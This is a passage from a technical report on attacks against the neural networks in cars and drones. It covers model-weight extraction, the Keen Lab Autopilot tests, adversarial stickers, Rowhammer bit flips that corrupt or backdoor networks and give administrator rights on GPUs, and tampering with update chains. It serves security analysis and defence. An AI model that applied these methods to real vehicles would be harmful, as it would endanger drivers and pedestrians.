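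These times come from a proof of concept. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and they calculated some slopes directly from the network instead of measuring them through queries. They also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which would take weeks without further optimisation. The target was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 52 per cent.

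Depth causes a more basic problem. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that some neurons are almost always on. Such a neuron rarely produces a bend, but the attacker cannot ignore it because it affects every answer. In their experiments, some neurons in deeper networks took exponentially more queries to switch. They propose recovering these neurons from their effect on the next layer. The resulting copy behaves like the original as long as those neurons stay on, which they nearly always do.

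Complete cryptanalytic extraction attacks still work only on tiny networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports copying networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs, but may not agree as closely on photographs. *Normal Alignment* (2026), which improves the search for signs, uses test pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Qaiss and colleagues consider the published cryptanalytic attacks inapplicable to the 16-bit convolutional networks they studied. The attacks are also hard to carry out through a camera, because they require very fine adjustments to inputs and pixel brightness changes in coarse steps.

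### Adding a probe

Someone who holds the device can combine both approaches. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) measured a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions only to determine whether a particular neuron was on or off. This is much easier than using the emissions to determine which of 35,000 values a weight has.

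To find a critical point, the attacker starts with one input that switches the neuron on and another that leaves it off. The attacker then tests the input halfway between them, keeps the half in which the switch occurs, and repeats. Because the probe shows which neuron switched, the attacker no longer has to sort the critical points afterwards. The method also works on neurons that rarely switch and on networks with pooling layers, which can hide bends from an attacker who sees only labels. It requires no second device for practice.

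The table shows how often the copies chose the same label as the original. The first network used 64-bit numbers, and the last two used 32-bit numbers.

| Network | Weights and biases | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that Carlini and colleagues attacked | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Larger network of dense layers | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet, with convolutions and pooling | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

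Coqueret and colleagues obtained these figures by assuming that the probe always gives the right answer, but in their measurements a single recording was right only 85.9 per cent of the time. Finding one critical point takes about 40 answers, and the chance that all 40 are right is 0.859⁴⁰, or 0.2 per cent. With a majority vote over 13 recordings, each answer is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the chance that all 40 are right rises to 96.1 per cent. The larger dense network would then require almost 900 million recordings.

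Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. In the shortened MobileNet, the largest error in a weight grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. But most of the disagreement between the copy and the original came from the final layer. That layer has no ReLU and therefore no critical points, so the researchers had to train a replacement from the labels. When they gave the copy the original's final layer instead, the two models agreed 99.56 per cent of the time.

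The experiment did not include 8-bit networks. Their coarse inputs would make each critical point harder to locate exactly, but an attacker could round every estimated weight to one of 256 values, which might correct many errors. It is also unclear whether a probe could track single neurons on a vehicle's GPU, where many switch at the same time.

### Training an imitation

The simpler alternative is to collect the model's outputs and train a new network on them. This works with any number format and does not require knowing the original's architecture. The imitator does not have to label the pictures, but still has to collect suitable ones and pay for training. The result is a surrogate rather than a copy, since even training the same network twice produces different weights.

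How closely an imitation matches the original depends heavily on the pictures used to train it. Coqueret and colleagues trained an imitation of the shortened MobileNet on the same random queries that their own attack had used. It agreed with the original on 21.1 per cent of real pictures, compared with 88.4 per cent for the copy made with the probe. An owner who records thousands of hours of real driving should do far better, so this comparison understates how well imitation would work in practice.

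In *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), a program on the same machine as the model uses Rowhammer to learn some bits of the stored weights. This works because whether a memory cell flips depends partly on the data in the neighbouring rows. Even a few bits narrow down a weight considerably. If the first three bits of an 8-bit weight are 010, its value must lie between 64 and 95. The attacker then trains a network, keeping its weights within the known ranges.

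The targets included ResNet and VGG networks, which are far larger than those in the purely cryptanalytic attacks, and the test data included German traffic signs. On a standard set of small images, copies of ResNet networks reached over 90 per cent accuracy. Attacks computed on the copies reduced the original's accuracy to about 1 or 2 per cent, nearly as low as white-box attacks did. But the attacker needs some of the training data, and Coqueret and colleagues note that the method only works on computers that keep the weights in working memory (DRAM), such as cloud servers. Many vehicle computers also use DRAM, but the attack has not been shown on a vehicle computer.

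### Keen Lab's study of Tesla Autopilot

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese research group Tencent Keen Security Lab, describes the best-known case in which access to a car's computer came before attacks on its vision. The researchers gained administrator rights on the Autopilot computer of a Tesla Model S running software from early 2018, then used this access to study how the car processed its camera images and to test altered images on it.

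The researchers first targeted Tesla's automatic wipers, which used a neural network to detect rain from camera images. They computed a perturbed image and showed it on a screen in front of the car, and the wipers started although the windscreen was dry.

The researchers then attacked lane recognition in two ways. Altering a lane marking could stop the car from detecting it, but the necessary changes were conspicuous, and the lab thought it would be difficult to carry out this attack unobtrusively on a moving Tesla. More worryingly, Autopilot detected a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection as a lane marking and steered the car towards the oncoming lane. In a separate demonstration, the researchers steered the car with a games controller by sending commands from the compromised computer, without fooling the neural network.

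Keen Lab published Tesla's reply with its findings. Tesla said drivers would not face a screen in front of the windscreen and could switch the wipers to manual. About the stickers, it said drivers can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to do so. Tesla's updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main vulnerability behind the steering demonstration.

The reply about the wipers is reasonable. The one about the lanes is weaker, since a driver may have little time to react when a car turns towards oncoming traffic. But it is doubtful that the sticker attack depended much on the break-in. Access let the researchers see how the system reacted and refine their tests, but an outsider could also think of a false lane marking and try it on their own car.

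Tesla has since replaced both the computer and the software, so the road tests are weak evidence about its current cars. But the TU Berlin researchers obtained administrator rights on one of the newer computers, and an attacker with the same access could again run altered images through the real networks, even without being able to copy the encrypted weights.

### Does theft make attacks on the road practical?

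On small image networks, a copy is almost as useful as the original for preparing attacks. Coqueret and colleagues altered pictures to fool their copies and tested them on the originals. In their detailed results, between 90 and 99 per cent of the attacks also worked on the originals, depending on the network and the method; the figures in the abstract are 95.8 and 96.7 per cent. Attacks on the shortened MobileNet succeeded as often as those on the other networks, even though its copy disagreed with the original on more than one picture in ten. Even partial copies helped in the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues.

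Without theft, the attacker has to rely on a public network or a home-made surrogate, and there is plenty of evidence that this can work. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from a widely used object detector and was designed to work across different detectors. In an attack by Liu and Hu, the attacker saw only the target's final answers, and a single object design misled seven networks that process 3D scenes, across three datasets. AdvRoad creates posters that blend into the road surface and make camera systems detect obstacles that aren't there. The posters reportedly work on different detectors and in different scenes, and they have been tested physically.

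Most of these targets were research models. The best evidence on production cars is less encouraging for an attacker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time on a particular system and function, but they generally did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than the original papers suggested.

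One likely reason is that commercial systems often keep a sign in memory after recognising it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore make the network miss it in every frame once it becomes readable. Making the car detect a false sign can be easier, because the attack may only need to work briefly.

Object tracking has a similar effect. Suppose a tracker drops a pedestrian only after the detector has missed them in ten consecutive frames. If an attack works in 60 per cent of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.6 per cent. It rises to 35 per cent if the attack works in 90 per cent of frames, and to 82 per cent if it works in 98 per cent. Real frames resemble one another, so the true differences would be smaller. Still, a modest increase in the per-frame success rate can make the tracker much more likely to drop the pedestrian,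 and this is where a stolen model would help most.

Combining sensors also makes attacks harder, since a sticker that fools a camera does nothing to a lidar or radar. It is not a complete defence, however. Gupta and Passerone cite work by Cao and colleagues, who used 3D-printed objects to attack cameras and lidar together. In the frustum attack, Hallyburton and colleagues placed false lidar points where they matched the camera image, so the two sensors appeared to agree. They tested it on five models that combine cameras and lidar, including systems that merge the data only at the tracking stage.

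The claim that theft makes physical attacks practical is therefore too strong. Attackers don't need a stolen model against some systems, and against others even a perfect copy of one network isn't enough, because they must also deceive the tracker and the remaining sensors. A thief who copies everything on the computer's storage is in a better position than one who has only measured the weights, because the copy includes the tracking and fusion programs. The thief can then test an attack against the network and these programs together before trying it on a road.

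## Can memory faults change what a model does?

A single flipped bit can ruin a neural network. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped one bit of a stored weight on an Nvidia workstation card, which cut the network's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Since then, researchers have used memory faults to take over computers and to damage networks whose weights they did not know. These attacks were carried out on workstation cards and a desktop PC, and used a program already running on the same machine. It is much less certain that they would work in a car or a drone.

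These attacks change the copy of the model in working memory after it has loaded, and leave the stored file intact. They can therefore work even if the manufacturer encrypted and signed the file and the vehicle checked it correctly at start-up. The change normally lasts until the computer loads the model again.

### Three flips in numbers

The damage depends on the number format and on which bit flips.

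A weight stored as the signed 8-bit integer 5 is 00000101 in binary. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives 10000101, or −123. With a step size of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. A single bit flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps.

Floating-point weights have no such limit. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the digits. The exponent bits of 0.5 are 01110. Flipping the first bit gives 11110, which multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Any weight between −1 and 1 has a 0 in that position, so this flip always makes the weight much larger in magnitude. Flipping the last digit bit only changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

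Biases are often 32-bit integers even when the weights have only 8 bits. One unit of such a bias is worth a scale s, which is the step size of the weights times the step size of the inputs. Flipping bit k, counting from zero, changes the bias by

±s × 2ᵏ.

If the weights have a step size of 0.01 and the inputs 0.02, then s is 0.0002. Flipping bit 3 changes the bias by 0.0016, and flipping bit 20 changes it by about 210.

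### Searching for damaging bits

Most bits in a quantised network have very little effect on its accuracy. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped up to 64 random bits in each of six image and speech networks, and the median accuracy of five of them barely changed. An attacker who can flip only a few bits therefore has to choose them well.

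Rakin, He and Fan published a method for choosing them in 2019. It requires the weights and some labelled test data. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the test data and calculate its loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse.
2. Calculate the gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if the weight rose slightly.
3. For each possible flip, multiply the gradient by the change in the weight. The result estimates how much the flip would increase the loss.
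4. Flip the most damaging bit, then repeat the search on the damaged network.

Suppose one weight is 5 and its gradient is −0.02 per step. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 128, so the estimated increase in loss is 2.56. Another weight is −50 and its gradient is 0.03. Flipping its top bit raises it to 78, for an estimated increase of 3.84, so the attacker would flip this bit first. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes small changes, and 128 steps is a large one. The attacker can check the best candidates by running the network.

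When Abumandour and colleagues used this search on their own networks, it reduced four of them to chance accuracy with 6 to 19 flips. A model would achieve chance accuracy by always giving the most common answer.

These figures are for an attacker who can flip any bit, but in real memory only some cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from one chip to the next. DeepHammer, which Yao, Rakin and Fan published in 2020, therefore searched only among the bits that an attacker could flip in a particular computer's memory. The attacker first tested their own share of the memory for vulnerable cells, then got the operating system to place parts of the model there, and then flipped the bits with Rowhammer.

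Researchers long thought quantisation protected models against less careful attacks. According to Abumandour and colleagues, Hong and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker who could not see where the bit flips landed could still damage a 32-bit floating-point network, because many of its weights had an exponent bit that was dangerous to flip. They found no such weights in the 8-bit version.

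### Causing one chosen error

Someone would probably notice a network performing at chance accuracy, so an attacker may prefer one that works normally except in one situation. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called a trigger.

The last layer of a sign classifier typically calculates a score for each type of sign, and the classifier picks the type with the highest score. Suppose one input to this layer is zero for all ordinary pictures, and its weight in the score for "80 km/h" is 0.5. If an attacker flips the weight's top exponent bit, the weight becomes 32,768. Ordinary pictures still give the same result, because zero times 32,768 is zero. But a sticker designed to raise this input to 0.01 adds about 328 to the "80 km/h" score, so the classifier labels every sign with the sticker as an 80 km/h sign.

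An input that is always zero is a simplification. In practice, the attacker has to find a weight that has little effect on ordinary pictures and a large effect on pictures with the trigger. ONEFLIP, an attack published in 2025, creates such a backdoor by flipping one bit. Abumandour and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who caused a chosen misclassification by changing one bias.

Accuracy tests on ordinary pictures would not reveal a good backdoor, so this attack is more worrying than one that only lowers accuracy. The attacker usually needs the model's weights, so a thief who copies the model from one car could use the copy to plan which bits to flip in another.

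### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Each access to a row also disturbs the rows next to it. If a program accesses a row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes. The program doesn't need to access the neighbouring row, which may belong to another program.

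Memory makers have added a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers fill that capacity by also accessing decoy rows.

Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory in 2014. Graphics cards seemed harder to attack because their memory, usually GDDR, responds more slowly and refreshes more often. GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues, was the first successful Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. It overcame the slow response by having many GPU threads access the memory in parallel. Flipping a bit on an Nvidia RTX A6000 took about 12,000 accesses, and the researchers found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested.

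The researchers then attacked five well-known image networks that used 16-bit floating-point weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. They assumed that the attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, as cloud customers sometimes do, and that error-correcting memory (ECC) was off. On the project's website, Lin and colleagues report no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100 server GPU.

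ECC would have corrected all eight flips, and Nvidia recommended switching it on. On the A6000, ECC slows neural networks by up to 10 per cent and takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory. With a 10 per cent slowdown, a driving network that took 30 milliseconds per frame would take 33, which leaves almost no margin at 30 frames a second.

### From one flip to full control

Rowhammer is more powerful when used against a GPU's page tables than when used to corrupt weights. Three research groups attacked page tables this way in 2026. These tables translate the addresses a program uses into locations in memory, and they normally prevent programs from reading one another's data.

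*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack in three steps. The attacker's program first gets the driver to place one of the program's page tables next to memory rows that the program can hammer. It then flips a bit so that an entry in the table points to the wrong location. Finally, it arranges for another of its page tables to be at that location. The program can now rewrite its own address translations, which lets it read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

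With this access, Lin and colleagues extracted the weights of a language model and the secret keys of an encryption library. They also reduced the accuracy of image networks from as much as 80 per cent to zero by changing one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library. The weights stayed intact, so checking only the weights would not have revealed the change.

The GPUBreach team then used the GPU to corrupt its driver, which runs on the main processor, and gained administrator rights over the whole computer. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, but the attack worked even with it switched on. Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gained administrator rights only with the IOMMU off. None of the three worked with ECC on. Google paid the GPUBreach team $600 for reporting the problem.

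### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

ECC stopped these attacks because they caused so few flips. Nvidia's workstation cards appear to protect each block of 16 bytes with one extra byte, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and to detect two. If three bits are wrong, the pattern can look like a single error in a different bit. The memory then flips that fourth bit and treats the data as correct.

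To defeat ECC, an attacker therefore needs two or three flips in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made this much more likely by increasing the total number of flips. Earlier attacks accessed the target's neighbours and the decoys about equally often. GPUThor accesses the neighbours far more often and uses decoys mainly when the memory's own defence is likely to act. The GPU normally merges repeated requests for the same row, so the attack also has to keep them separate.

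| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Main result | Worked with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Ruined image networks | No |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Administrator rights, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Administrator rights, IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Administrator rights, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | Administrator rights | Yes |
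| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | Administrator rights | Not tested |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 | Administrator rights | Not tested |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 | Administrator rights | Not tested |

The figures for the four earlier attacks come from their own papers, so the conditions differed. But Lin and colleagues also ran GPUHammer's method and their own on the same A6000 for the same length of time. GPUHammer's method produced 22 flips, and theirs produced 57,247. With ECC off, the time to gain administrator rights fell from almost 22 hours to about one minute.

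A rough calculation shows why the number of flips matters so much. If flips fall at random, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

flips² ÷ (2 × number of blocks).

On the A5000, GPUThor caused an average of 23,597 flips per memory bank, each of which has about 4.2 million blocks. The formula gives 66 pairs of flips in the same block per bank, and the researchers found about 77. GPUHammer's method caused about 165 flips per bank on the same card, and the formula gives 0.003 pairs for that number. GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips but, by this estimate, about 20,000 times as many pairs. Across all four cards, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

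#### What happened when ECC was on

The researchers counted those 389 blocks with ECC disabled. They could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because a cloud provider owned the other three cards and did not let them change the setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained administrator rights on all four cards with ECC enabled, which goes beyond what the paper shows.

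On the A6000, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one error with three bit flips that ECC silently miscorrected, leaving wrong data. Each uncorrectable error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour.

The researchers also gained administrator rights in two ways. The first used an uncorrectable error, after which programs can go on using the wrong data for up to 10 milliseconds before the GPU shuts them down. This was long enough to take over the computer if the IOMMU was off. The second used a silent error, which left the GPU running and let them take over the computer even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

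The evidence for the second method is a single silent error on one card, although the A5000 had two blocks with three flips, which suggests that such errors are not unique to that card. The first method has stronger evidence, since 26 of the 94 uncorrectable errors were suitable for it. In the researchers' tests, GPUThor caused no flips on cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6.

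ECC is still worth switching on. It corrects single flips, turns most of the remaining errors into crashes, and makes an attack take days instead of minutes. But while a crash in the cloud loses a customer some work, a crash in a moving car may leave it without perception until the GPU restarts, which can be dangerous.

### Damaging a network without knowing its weights

CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, challenges the idea that quantisation protects a network from badly aimed flips. Quantised networks keep a few sets of numbers in high precision because rounding them would hurt accuracy. In image networks these are mainly the biases, and in language models they are mostly the weights of normalisation layers, which rescale the data between other layers. These high-precision numbers make up a small share of the stored bits, so random flips rarely hit them.

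When a flip does hit a high-precision number, such as a bias, it tends to do far more damage than a flip in an 8-bit weight. In the six smaller networks, a random flip in a typical set of biases changed the output scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as one in a typical set of 8-bit weights, measured by the squared change. In ResNet18, one random flip among the high-precision numbers lowered the median accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights did not lower it.

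The size of the shift is one reason. Suppose a layer's outputs are 8-bit integers with a step size of 0.02, ranging from −2.56 to 2.54. With the scale of 0.0002 used above, flipping bit 15 of a bias shifts the result by about 6.55, more than the entire range, so the output gets stuck at its highest or lowest value. Flipping any higher bit does the same, which makes 17 of the bias's 32 bits capable of this effect. The layer also adds the bias at every position in the picture, whereas an altered weight has no effect where its input is zero.

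An attacker therefore doesn't have to hit an exact bit. They need to know the architecture to locate the biases, but they don't need the weights, gradients or test data. Measurements like those described earlier could reveal the architecture even if the manufacturer has encrypted the weights well.

#### Why a larger target helps

Abumandour and colleagues calculated how this changes the attacker's chances. They assumed that the attacker had tested one gibibyte of memory, or 262,144 pages of 4,096 bytes, and that one bit in 100 million was vulnerable. The chance that at least one of those pages has a vulnerable cell at one particular position is then

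262,144 ÷ 100,000,000, or about 0.26 per cent.

If each page of the model that the attacker targets contains 36 biases of 32 bits, the attacker can use any of 1,152 bit positions. The expected number of suitable cells rises to about 3, and the chance of finding at least one to 95 per cent. For the networks in the study, that chance was between 94.8 and 100 per cent. An attack that needed 28 exact bits would almost certainly fail.

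That memory was also less vulnerable than any of the 40 ordinary memory modules in an earlier study, where the median was 33 vulnerable bits per million. In simulations with such resistant memory, CoarseHammer reduced networks to chance accuracy in up to 84 per cent of runs. DeepHammer, the 2019 search and a third attack never did, although in all three the attacker knew at least most of the weight bits.

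Assuming every chosen bit flipped, CoarseHammer reduced the six smaller networks to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8 per cent of runs. It did the same to four language models within 64 flips in at least 81.5 per cent of runs. On the four networks where the 2019 search had needed 6 to 19 flips, successful CoarseHammer runs typically needed two to four.

#### The test on a real computer

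The researchers also ran the complete attack on a desktop computer with an Intel processor, current software and memory with a built-in Rowhammer defence. The attacking program, which had no special privileges, steered parts of the model to vulnerable memory while the victim's program loaded the model. The table shows the median results when the attacker used 16 vulnerable pages.

| Network | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance accuracy |
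|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | Small pictures, ten categories | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | Small pictures, ten categories | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | Small pictures, ten categories | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | Is there a person in the picture? | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% |
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Four language models | Multiple-choice questions | 56.5–63.3% | 25.0% | 25% |

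The person detector is the closest of these to a vehicle's task, and after the attack it performed barely better than chance. Unintended bit flips crashed the victim's program in less than 3 per cent of cases for the smaller networks, and never for the language models.

#### Range limits and a second network

Range restriction, a defence that cuts off unusually large values between layers, did not reduce CoarseHammer's success rate. An 8-bit network already cuts off values at the ends of its range, and a channel stuck at one of those ends looks valid. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent, but the rate stayed above 96 per cent on the other five networks.

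The researchers also tested DeepDyve, a defence that runs a smaller second network and compares its answers with the main network's. If they disagree, the main network processes the input again. This helps against a brief computing error, but damaged biases produce the same wrong answer again. The researchers flipped 20 bits in each of the two networks, since an attacker who can find the biases in one can probably find them in the other. DeepDyve then flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs.

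Abumandour and colleagues count this as a failure because the defence did not restore the right answers. A reliable warning alone would be valuable in a car, which could then stop relying on the network. But DeepDyve also raised false alarms on 9 per cent of inputs before the attack. At 30 frames a second, that would be almost three false alarms every second, so a car would need a better way to tell a real fault from ordinary disagreement.

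Many other defences protect only the weights, partly because researchers thought the biases were too small a target for Rowhammer. Protecting the biases should also add little overhead because they are so small.

### Voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults

An attacker who holds the device can also cause errors in the chip that runs the network. This works on the same principle as the voltage faults that defeat secure boot, but it targets the network's calculations. A brief voltage drop can affect a large part of the chip, so the attacker can't easily control which calculations go wrong. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents in the wiring beneath it and can limit the fault to a smaller area. A laser, whose light releases charge in silicon, can be more precise still, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's package first.

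How long the effect lasts depends on what the fault changes. A wrong intermediate result usually affects only one frame, and object tracking can normally bridge such a short gap. A changed weight affects every frame until the computer reloads the model.

CoarseHammer can flip bits only in DRAM, so it can't change weights held inside the chip, but physical faults can. Abumandour and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used a laser to cause errors in on-chip memory, and one in which a user of a shared FPGA caused such errors for another user.

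Coils and lasers are probably more useful for examining a captured drone on a bench than for disturbing a car's perception, since cutting a camera cable would be easier than fitting either one inside the car. Software attacks such as CLKSCREW and VoltJockey require no equipment at the vehicle, but the attacking program needs access to the processor's voltage and frequency controls.

### Could Rowhammer reach a vehicle?

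GPUHammer and its successors ran on workstation cards, and CoarseHammer ran on a desktop computer. Many on-board computers, including Nvidia's Jetson modules, use LPDDR, a low-power type of memory also found in phones. The number of flips on an A5000 is therefore weak evidence of how many would occur on a Jetson.

However, the difference in memory does not guarantee safety. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which LPDDR4 needed only 4,800 accesses to flip a bit, compared with 10,000 for the DDR4 memory used in many desktop computers. They also cite an attack on LPDDR memory that used the GPU built into an ARM chip. A Jetson has a similar layout, with ARM processor cores and a GPU that share one memory. An attack on a Jetson is therefore plausible, but its success would depend on the particular memory chips and their built-in defences.

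Nvidia issued a security notice about GPUThor in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which provides shared computing for researchers, the notice covers both Nvidia's GPUs and its systems-on-chip, the kind of chip used in a Jetson. Nvidia says the risk varies with the memory, the platform and its settings. It recommends data-centre products where more assurance is needed, but this is of little help to drone makers. It also recommends switching on ECC where available, using the IOMMU to isolate the GPU, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets.

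Getting access is probably a bigger obstacle for the attacker than the type of memory. All these attacks need a program on the same machine, and Rowhammer only affects nearby rows in the same memory, so a malicious app on a separate infotainment computer could not flip bits in the driving computer. It might if the manufacturer ran both systems on one central computer with shared memory. CoarseHammer's program must also be running while the network loads, which in a vehicle may happen only at start-up.

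An attacker may not always need a local program. Abumandour and colleagues cite Nethammer, an attack that caused bit flips through network requests. But flipping bits in a neural network's biases remotely would probably be much harder, since CoarseHammer relies on close control over where the model's data lies in memory.

An owner or thief has less reason to use Rowhammer, because installing an altered model is more reliable once they have broken secure boot. The attack would be more useful to an intruder who can run an unprivileged program on the driving computer. That intruder may do better to use Rowhammer to gain full control of the computer, as in GPUBreach, than to flip bits in individual weights. Attacking many vehicles this way would take more work than exploiting a software flaw, because the vulnerable memory cells differ between vehicles and the program would have to find them in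 each one.

Better memory should eventually make Rowhammer attacks harder. In 2024, the DDR5 standard gained a feature that counts the accesses to each row and signals when neighbouring rows need a refresh. MITRE notes research suggesting that this prevents Rowhammer in many cases, although it can considerably reduce performance and increase energy use. Because the feature is built into the hardware, a software update cannot add it to vehicles already on the road.

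## Can an altered model be installed through updates, suppliers or the vehicle's network?

An attacker can install an altered model by changing it before the manufacturer signs it, or by taking over the computer that checks the signature. In a well-designed update system, controlling only the server or the mobile connection should not be enough to install one. Researchers have put backdoors into the models of Android apps and into an accelerator on a development board. No one is publicly known to have sent an altered driving model to cars through a manufacturer's update system.

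Unlike a bit flip in memory, an altered file survives a restart, and the same file works in every vehicle with the same computer.

### How an update reaches a car

A model update typically passes through the carmaker's build system, a signing service, an update server, a mobile network and the car's gateway. The gateway is the computer that separates the car's outside connections from its internal networks.

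| Stage | What an attacker must control | What can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Training data, the unsigned model, or the tools that quantise and compile it | Restricted access and tests of the finished model; signature checks don't help |
| Signing | The private key, or an account that can get files signed | Keys in protected hardware; a rule that several people must sign |
| Update server | The server and its files | The car's signature check, if the server does not hold the signing key |
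| Mobile network and gateway | The connection, or the gateway itself | A signature check on the driving computer |
| Installation | The driving computer, with administrator rights | Secure boot, if it also covers the model file |
| Later downgrade | A way to deliver an old model with a valid signature | A version counter that never goes down |

Secure boot checks programs, so it may not check a model, which is data. If the carmaker stores models outside the files that secure boot covers, an intruder with administrator rights can replace one, and the car will load the altered model at the next start. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends checking a model's signature right after the download and again immediately before loading the model into memory.

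Downgrades matter because an old model's signature remains mathematically valid, so an attacker doesn't need to forge one. Suppose a thief copies version 3 of a model and designs a sticker that fools it, and the carmaker then releases a retrained version 4. If the thief can get version 3 back into a car, the sticker works again.

### How Uptane splits the authority to sign

If a single key can approve any update, whoever steals it can install software in every car. Uptane, a published standard for software updates in ground vehicles, divides the power to approve updates between two repositories.

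The Image repository holds the approved files and a signed list of their names, sizes and hashes (short fingerprints that change if the file changes). People control this repository and update it fairly rarely, so the carmaker can keep its most important keys offline. The Director repository selects which file each control unit in a particular car should install and signs these instructions automatically. It has to be online, which makes its keys easier to steal.

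Suppose an attacker steals all the Director's keys and wants to install an altered pedestrian detector:

1. The attacker signs an instruction to install a file with the altered model's hash.
2. The car's main update computer checks the signature on the instruction, which is valid.
3. The computer looks up the same file name in the Image repository's signed list and finds a different hash.
4. The computer rejects the update.

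The stolen keys let the attacker choose among genuine files, including older ones. To prevent downgrades, the carmaker can give each file a release counter that both repositories must agree on. The car then refuses any file whose counter is lower than the installed file's. Uptane recommends this counter but does not require it. An attacker who has only the Image repository's keys can list an altered file but cannot order any car to install it.

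Each repository also divides signing among four roles. Root lists the valid keys and can revoke them. Targets signs the names and hashes of files, Snapshot records which versions belong together, and Timestamp shows whether anything is new. The signed information expires, so a car with a reliable clock can detect when someone keeps sending it old information.

Root can also require several keys for one role. If a role needs two of three keys, and each key has an independent 1 per cent chance of theft in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

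3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent.

The independence is important. Three keys on the same server offer little more protection than one, since a single break-in exposes them all.

Uptane lets control units with little computing power use a weaker check called "partial verification", which covers only the Director's instructions. An attacker who stole the Director's key and took over the car's main update computer could install anything on such a unit. A computer that can run a driving model can easily do the full check, so a carmaker has no good reason to use the weaker one there.

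A bigger limitation is that the Uptane standard does not cover physical tampering, malware inside a trusted package, a compromised build system, or problems with programming control units through the diagnostic connection. It therefore protects mainly against remote intruders, and much less against owners, suppliers and mechanics.

### How a software load reaches an aircraft

Aircraft do not normally install flight software on their own over a mobile network. A mechanic loads it while the aircraft is on the ground, usually in these steps:

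1. The supplier builds a loadable software part, a package that contains the software, a part number, a list of compatible hardware and checksums. ARINC 665, an industry standard, defines the format. An attacker at this stage must control the supplier's build system. Certification tests may expose a model that works badly, but could miss one that fails only when it sees a trigger.
2. The supplier or aircraft maker signs the package and sends it to the airline. An attacker who intercepts it needs the signing key, or the airline's signature check will fail.
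3. The mechanic transfers the package from the airline's software library to the aircraft with a maintenance laptop or a dedicated data loader. An attacker must control the library, the laptop or the loader. A signature check on board can stop the attack, but many older aircraft have none.
4. The receiving unit compares the checksums and confirms that the software suits its hardware.
5. The mechanic compares the part number that the unit reports with the aircraft's approved configuration.

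The last two steps are good at catching damaged files and honest mistakes but weak against an attacker, who can calculate new checksums for an altered file and leave the part number unchanged. If the aircraft does not check the signature itself, its protection depends on the security of every computer that handles the file after the airline's last check. A maintenance laptop that also connects to the internet would be an obvious target.

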